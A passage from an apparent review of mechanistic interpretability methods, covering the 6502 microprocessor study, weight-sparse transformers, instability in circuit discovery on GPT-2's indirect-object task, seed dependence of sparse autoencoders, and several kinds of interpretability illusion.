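Researchers can also have complete access to a well-designed machine and learn little from it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording could record and change anything in the simulation while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

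In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, because those transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needs and another does not. A careless researcher might instead conclude that one of them was a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording expected that such findings would probably not generalize to other games.

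A student of computer engineering would explain the chip in terms of registers that hold numbers, an arithmetic unit that combines them, and a cycle of reading and carrying out instructions. That explanation does carry over to games nobody has tried. The methods revealed some real structure but did not recover this explanation. For example, an algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several "types" of transistor on a chip that has only one physical type.

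Jonas and Kording's study is evidence against the idea that interventions are enough. Removing a transistor provides evidence that playing the game does not, as the argument for mechanisms claims, but a claim about the wrong units applies only to the game on which it was tested. Interpretability researchers have better experiments than removing one part at a time. For instance, activating the features for California in place of those for Texas tests a specific guess about what those features do. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. They did not test whether the methods now used on language models would recover the chip's registers.

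### Where trained networks match and where they don't

| Property | Designed machine | Ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record of the parts | Within manufacturing tolerances | Yes, every weight |
| Repeatability | Copies vary and wear out | Copies are identical |
| Intervention | Often slow or destructive | Cheap and reversible |
| Specification | Written before construction | None that covers every input |
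| Parts measured separately | Yes | Partly, with imperfect tools |
| Weak interaction | Designers enforce it | Training does not require it |
| Operating limits | Measured for most parts | Largely unknown |
| Margin and uncertainty | Estimates of both | Margin only, on inputs someone runs |

Researchers have better access to networks than to designed machines, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that experiments on networks are perfectly repeatable. But because copies of a network don't vary, a second copy is no protection against a prompt that makes the first one fail. The National Academies contrast a design in which 90% of the devices work with one in which there is a 90% chance that they all work. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% with the first design, but doesn't help with the second.

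The features that networks lack are mostly ones that engineers build into machines. Training rewards a network's outputs on examples, and the bracket task showed that two different rules can earn the same reward. Developers may write down how a chatbot should behave, but nobody assembles its weights part by part to meet that description. In place of a specification, interpretability researchers have the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the principle of explanatory optimism, and argue that interpretability research is intractable without it.

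It is also unclear what the parts are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested two tools for finding them on a small language model whose parts they already knew. Each of its five MLPs has 8,192 neurons, and only eight can be active on a given token. They gave a sparse autoencoder the right number of parts and measured how closely its directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 is a perfect match. The closest matches averaged 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. The tools described the parts only approximately, even under these favorable conditions.

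The parts of a transformer don't necessarily interact weakly, because any attention head or MLP can affect any later one through the residual stream. Its developers also don't have a known range of inputs outside which they shouldn't rely on it.

When a model refuses a request with 98% probability, a researcher can easily compute the margin, which is how far the model was from complying. But to say anything about an untested prompt, the researcher also needs a limit on how much that probability could change, and no one can provide a useful one for large language models. Compact proofs, which derive guarantees from the weights of very small networks, are an attempt to provide such limits.

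### Training networks with cleaner structure

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train the missing structure into the network. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, which left only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. To compare these with ordinary dense models, they wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall performance.

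The circuits vary in how separate they are from the rest of the network. The main components of the circuit that closes quotation marks have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. A circuit that counts brackets is less separate, with 283 connections to the rest of the network and another 1,217 through components that the short description leaves out.

The bracket counter is nonetheless the best evidence here that cleaner structure helps with new inputs. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues found that an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. An average is a poor way to count. In the simplified example below, which uses invented numbers, the later head treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.07.

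| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | flat, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | nested, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | nested, wrong |

They predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so that prediction held for different networks as well as new inputs. They did not ask anyone to look for failures from outputs alone. A tester doing so might well have tried very long lists, but seems less likely to have thought of putting a stray bracket in a comment.

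A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives reason for caution about how researchers extract these circuits. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but the same search also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which the model had to put "is" after male names and "when" after female names.

Another of its experiments shows the same problem as the two bracket rules. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The search ran 100 times on sentences of this kind, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model still gave the right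 pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the extracted circuits gave it almost none. These circuits were small and readable but made the wrong prediction about new inputs. The replication attributes the failure to the search procedure, not to sparse training. It also removed components by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values, which may give more faithful circuits.

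Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single nonzero weights without choosing a task. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the performance lost by removing it everywhere, and if keeping it only in the other places restored no more than 25%. They discarded rules that applied to more than half of the text.

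| Model | Weights passing on the text used to write the rule | Passing on fresh text | Passing reliably over ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The drop between the first two columns of figures gives a limited measure of projectibility. On fresh text, the pass rate keeps about 95% of its original value in the sparse code model and about 42% in Pythia-70m. How well a mechanistic description carries over therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the method. However, the fresh text came from the same source as the original, so this tests only in-distribution inputs. Some of the gap between the models also arises because single weights in dense models have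 tiny effects that are hard to distinguish from noise. Even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no reliable short description.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, which have cleaner structure, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier. At a fixed size, a sparser model is easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and prediction, but they could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed doing so as an open problem in November 2026.

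Limiting how many neurons are active, as Korznikov and colleagues do, may take fewer resources. A language model described each of their neurons, then used the description to pick out new passages that activate it. It was right 87% of the time for these neurons and 61% of the time for those of a dense model that predicts text equally well, where guessing would give 50%. The sparse model needed an MLP eight times as wide as the dense model's. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a network about 2.3 times as wide to perform equally well. All 35 had five layers, started from the same random seed and learned from simple children's stories, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much wider a large language model would need to be.

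## How a circuit or feature claim depends on the data used to find it

Researchers usually find a circuit in six steps. They choose a task with a set of prompts, a score for how well the network does the task, and a replacement for the components they ablate. They then search for the components that affect the score, label what each one does, and check how faithfully the circuit reproduces the full network. A different choice at any step can lead to a different circuit.

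The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how it completes sentences about one person giving something to another. One of them reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Three steps are enough to find it:

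1. List the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do this. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Previous-token heads and induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

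### Where data enters the search

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. In every sentence, the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once. A rule that discards repeated names therefore gives the same answer as a rule that picks the name that is not the subject of the last clause, much as the two bracket rules agreed on the whole training set.

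Researchers compare circuits found on different prompts using an overlap score, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the circuit search each time. The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

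In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that wording mattered much more. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, its circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over many prompts may hide such differences. Wu and colleagues also designed a search method whose results vary less when the prompts are resampled, so some of the instability is noise that better methods can remove.

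The score used to find a circuit determines which part of the behavior the circuit explains. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. But the model gave that name an average probability of only 49%, and the logit difference ignores every word except the two names. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran one search method several times with two different scores. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the score covered only the choice of name, and 0.34 when it covered the probabilities of all possible next words.

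Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but each contain three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what these sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore leaves out whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) illustrate the problem with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers ablate it by setting its value to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if they replace its value with the value from another input, which changes nothing. They conclude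 that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies how to ablate the rest of the model.

The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two common methods on six tasks and five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

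The circuit found also depends on the size of the components searched. When Li and Subramani searched among whole attention heads and MLPs, most of the same components recurred across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples.

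The label researchers give a component also depends on the inputs they studied. Earlier researchers labeled induction heads by their copying, but in the indirect object circuit these heads mainly supply the position of the first "John". A researcher who applied the old label to the heads in these sentences would have misdescribed what they contribute.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated this check with other reasonable kinds of ablation and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. The score also depended on which name came first and on how many three-name sentences went into the averages. On some individual prompts it reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues argue that such extremes are mostly harmless, because the score divides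 by the full model's effect, which is small in those cases.

A circuit's size depends on the level of faithfulness required. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that the circuit for the indirect object task in one model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%.

A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, 87% of the original logit difference. They also left every MLP in place, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

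### Prompts that should break the algorithm

The three-step algorithm has nothing to output if both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that named Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The circuit helped them predict a weakness on new inputs, although they accept that somebody could have found it without the circuit. But the model still gave the right name the higher probability about three times in four, which the algorithm does not explain.

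In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the circuit and the full model on similar sentences, some with a third "Mary". The table gives the logit differences.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
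| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On sentences that repeat both names, the circuit did better than the full model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit was found on sentences where only "John" repeats, so it includes paths into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but from no other name. Averaging out everything outside the circuit erased the second "Mary" before it could reach those heads, which left "John", the wrong answer, as the only repeated name to suppress. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

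Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again, using the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections for each additional "Mary". These circuits reproduced 76% to 80% of the model's logit difference. So the list of heads carried over to the new sentences, but the list of connections was incomplete and the three-step algorithm was wrong. The algorithm has no step that depends on the order of the names, but one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

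The model's logit difference fell by 39% with a second "Mary" and by 65% with a third. Somebody who had only seen the model succeed on the original sentences would probably have expected it to do equally well on these. The circuit's logit difference fell by 13% with the second "Mary" and was slightly above its original value with the third. The algorithm, taken literally, leaves the model with no preference between the names when both appear twice. None of these predictions was close, though the algorithm correctly suggested that repeating "Mary" would make the model perform worse.

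### Several circuits for one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer on a larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a text such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains. The variants differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit on each one and tested it on the other. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights.

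| Result | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit was, by more than sampling noise could explain. Some failures may therefore be small, but others were large. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list was 93% faithful on those questions and 27% faithful on questions about the eighth.

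The overlap scores poorly predict which circuits will transfer. Pairs in which both circuits transferred had no more connections in common than pairs in which only one did. Even pairs that failed in both directions shared most of their connections, so a researcher who saw only the diagrams might well expect each circuit to work on the other's prompts. Transfer in only one direction is also ambiguous, because one variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two mechanisms may differ but share some parts.

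Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score without revealing that the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. They searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. That circuit was 92% faithful on addition and 70% on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 12% on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had apparently merged two mechanisms into one circuit.

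The proposed remedy is to group the prompts before searching. For each prompt, the method estimates how much each connection contributes to the answer and keeps the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar sets, and the search runs separately on each group. When the prompts came from a mixture of tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task.

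The results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the variants, and in four of the seven the new circuits clearly specialized in one variant or the other. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants in each of these mixtures, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know.

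*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also found that circuits for individual indirect-object prompts form distinct clusters. Across languages, the components were often the same, but the signals passing between them differed.

If a task has several circuits, extrapolating to a new prompt requires knowing which one the model will use. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to groups. A researcher could run the prompt and estimate each connection's contribution, but running it would also reveal the model's answer. Wu and colleagues are pessimistic because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways, and if each phrasing may use its own circuit, nobody can find them all. The problem is more manageable if a few circuits cover most phrasings, and the reuse of all 26 heads in the sentences with extra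 "Marys" is some evidence that they do.

### How features depend on text and chance

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The dictionaries shared 30% of their entries for the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 each. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

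Longer training and smaller dictionaries raised the shared fraction. Penalizing large strengths, as in the formula given earlier, also raised it compared with keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries. Earlier studies found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2 using smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty. The low figures are therefore partly due to the type of autoencoder, but dictionary size also matters, and the dictionaries for large models are very large.

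Entries found with only one seed can still be meaningful. One dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A short description of it predicted well where it would be active, even though the entry matched to it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Dependence on the seed is a problem mainly for claims of absence. If a researcher searches one dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none, another seed might have produced one. A claim that a particular entry responds to court citations is less vulnerable, since researchers can test it on new text whether or not a second autoencoder learns the same entry.

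The training text limits which features an autoencoder can find, whatever its random seed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, an autoencoder that learns only by reconstructing those activations cannot reliably separate the two without further assumptions. For example, if all the code in the training text is Python, the features for "code" and "Python" are always active together. Suppose their directions d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and both features always have strength s. The autoencoder can use two entries, or one entry that points along d₁ + d₂. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 2λs for two entries and √2·λs for one, so training favors the merged entry.

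On a program written in Java, only d₁ is active. The closest the merged entry can come to d₁ is (d₁ + d₂)/2, which includes some of the Python direction and leaves a squared error of half the squared length of d₁. A label such as "Python code" would have passed every test on the original text. Features can also extend well beyond their training data, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did when it responded to pictures, but researchers need to test features on data from outside the training text to find out which ones do.

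### More than one explanation for the same evidence

More data reduces sampling noise but may still leave several explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For instance, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

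The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly when run alone. The researchers then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted the interpretations consistent with the circuit's activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, with some for both algorithms.

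Widening a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Large language models are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is unclear how many interpretations would fit them.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it is good enough for predicting or controlling the network. For extrapolation, a researcher can use any of the rival explanations if they all make the same predictions in the new regime. Otherwise, the researcher has the same problem as with the two bracket rules, and for a large network nobody can list all the rivals to test.

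Chen and colleagues found different circuits in GPT-2 by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of their indirect object circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. This 4.1% overlap is about what chance would produce. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task. However, they set everything outside a circuit to zero and checked only whether the circuit ranked the right name higher, which is a lenient test of whether it works like the full model.

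Their smallest circuit suggests how lenient the test is. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP and a single attention head to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the full model. It may succeed on its own because it lowers the score of every name it attends to, and "John" appears twice.

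## Explanations that pass their tests and are still wrong

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that passes its tests but misdescribes the network. Illusions arise in at least four ways. More testing of the same kind would not have exposed most of these illusions, and only some resemble errors that occur when predicting a network's behavior from its outputs.

### One neuron, several meanings

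In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most. The theme of the top sentences for neuron 221 changed with the dataset. Among questions posted on Quora, they were about what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

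Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. The pattern changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the activations seemed just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns for 27 of 33.

BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and often share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences along the same direction in another dataset share a different topic. Annotators also added some patterns of their own, since one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences.

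Some meanings did carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

A second dataset exposed the mistake in the song label at once, while more Quora questions would only have made the label seem better supported. A behavioral generalization can fail in the same way, such as when a model answers one website's questions well and another's badly. The parity objection is right about this kind of illusion, and the remedy for both kinds of evidence is to test on a different dataset.

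### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Interventions are supposed to catch wrong labels. In a common one, called patching, a researcher runs the network on input A, stores some activations, and inserts them while the network runs on input B. A subspace patch inserts only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction v of length 1:

patched h = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose a network should output +1 on input A and −1 on input B. A signal s, which already has the correct value, bypasses one layer and reaches the output. That layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is s + 2h₂. The first activation equals s but has no effect on the output. The second would change the output if it changed, but it is zero on every real input. The layer's activations (h₁, h₂) are therefore (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and the layer contributes nothing to the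 answer.

Next, we patch from A into B along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are v·h_A = 1/√2 and v·h_B = −1/√2. They differ by √2, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1) to h_B = (−1, 0).

| Patched into the run on B | Layer's activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| h₁ only | (1, 0) | −1 |
| h₂ only | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | +1 |

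Only the diagonal patch changes the answer. It turns a difference in h₁, which nothing uses, into a value of h₂ that no real input produces. A researcher who tried only that patch would conclude that the network uses the layer to distinguish between inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. Here, the patch was meant to make the model respond as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They ran the search in an MLP that contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream at the same depth. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the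 wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero, like h₁ in the example. The weights do this to at least three-quarters of the dimensions in that MLP's activations. Without the disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction lost little. The search even found a stronger direction when the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, so the effect can hardly come from what the MLP had learned.

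In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method. They argue that good explanations also fail the removal test. Their example is equivalent to the one above, except that they count the bypassing signal s as a third activation in the same layer, so the output weights on (h₁, h₂, s) are (0, 2, 1). Patching s is the explanation everyone accepts, but the direction of s also has a disconnected part, since raising s by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the proper effect.

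Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues got that figure without restoring the length. When the length is restored, the output reaches 5 and the accepted explanation passes. But the diagonal direction also reaches 5 after the same treatment, so the test still cannot distinguish the two. It does distinguish them when the layer contains only h₁ and h₂, because removing h₁ leaves h₂, and patching h₂ does nothing. The test's result therefore depends on what the researcher counts as part of the layer.

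Makelov and colleagues accept that their toy example has this weakness and show that rotating its coordinates makes the diagonal direction look like the faithful one. They reply that the boundaries in a real transformer are not arbitrary, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the model's confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about half on the measure in the table. Makelov and colleagues answer that several heads normally carry this signal, so moving the preference by nearly half is a large effect for one component. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a further experiment, in which patches made a larger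 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The search in that experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

The two sides mostly agree about what happens inside the model. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results: the model gave the intended answer about 70% of the time for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They also expect directions like the diagonal one to be common, but consider them facts about the geometry of activations. Whether such a direction is misleading depends on what researchers claim about it. They can correctly say that patching it will weaken the model's preference for the right name. But if they say the model uses this MLP to keep track of the names' order, they will wrongly expect patching the whole MLP to have a similar effect.

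A different intervention exposed the mistake. More prompts would not have, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Interventions provide extra evidence, but they also carry the risk of this kind of mistake. Behavioral generalizations have no close counterpart to it, because they don't identify which part of the network produces the behavior, and testing them never puts the network into a state that no input produces.

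### Maps that can match anything

A high-level causal model is a short algorithm whose variables supposedly match parts of the network. For the names task, one such algorithm checks whether the giver's name came first or second, then outputs the other name. Researchers test the match by copying the activations that supposedly hold a variable from a run on one input into a run on another, then checking whether the network's answer changes the same way the algorithm's does. They locate those activations with a reversible map that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, such as the rotation used in distributed alignment search.

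Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible answer.
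4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

The map first gives each state that arises in a layer its own code, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than listed inputs. The researcher can then assign any coordinate to a variable, and that coordinate's value is enough to look up what the variable should be.

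The second step handles patches, which swap a coordinate between two inputs. A swap produces a mixed code that no ordinary input has, so the map can send that code to any unused state. The match is perfect because the map itself carries out the algorithm, sending each mixed code to a state from which the rest of the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. For example, if the algorithm requires a certain swap to change "Mary" to "John", the map sends the mixed code to a state that yields "John".

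The fifth assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. A network that accepts `())(` cannot match the nested bracket rule on that string, because the two disagree even before patching. But every algorithm that meets this restriction fits equally well, so the match gives no evidence about which one the network uses.

In practice, flexible maps succeeded even where the fifth assumption was false. Sutter and colleagues trained them on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a neural network as the map, the names algorithm matched models with random weights 100% of the time, even though those models cannot do the task. Rotations achieved a near-perfect match only once the model had finished training. On a different task, however, one algorithm never matched better than about 50% with any map, probably because the maps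 were too small.

The maps passed on prompts they had not seen, so more prompts of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. They failed when the test prompts used names absent from training. A flexible map can therefore memorize how to handle particular names, and testing it on new names can catch this. The direction in GPT-2's MLP had passed that test, so no single check catches both mistakes. Restricting the map to rotations also blocks the construction, but this assumes that networks store information in a form that rotations can find.

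Philosophers faced a similar problem with brains and other physical systems. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early proposal that a system carries out an algorithm if some mapping makes the system's states follow the algorithm's steps. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too lax. Geiger and colleagues think the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction.

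Statisticians face the same problem when they fit a model to a network's outputs, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce any finite set of outputs. They guard against it by penalizing complexity and testing on new cases, and researchers can use both methods for maps too.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results on networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to predict which tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the AUC-ROC scores of these predictions overlapped for the trained and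 random networks. The scores fell to about chance only when each token received new random activations every time it appeared.

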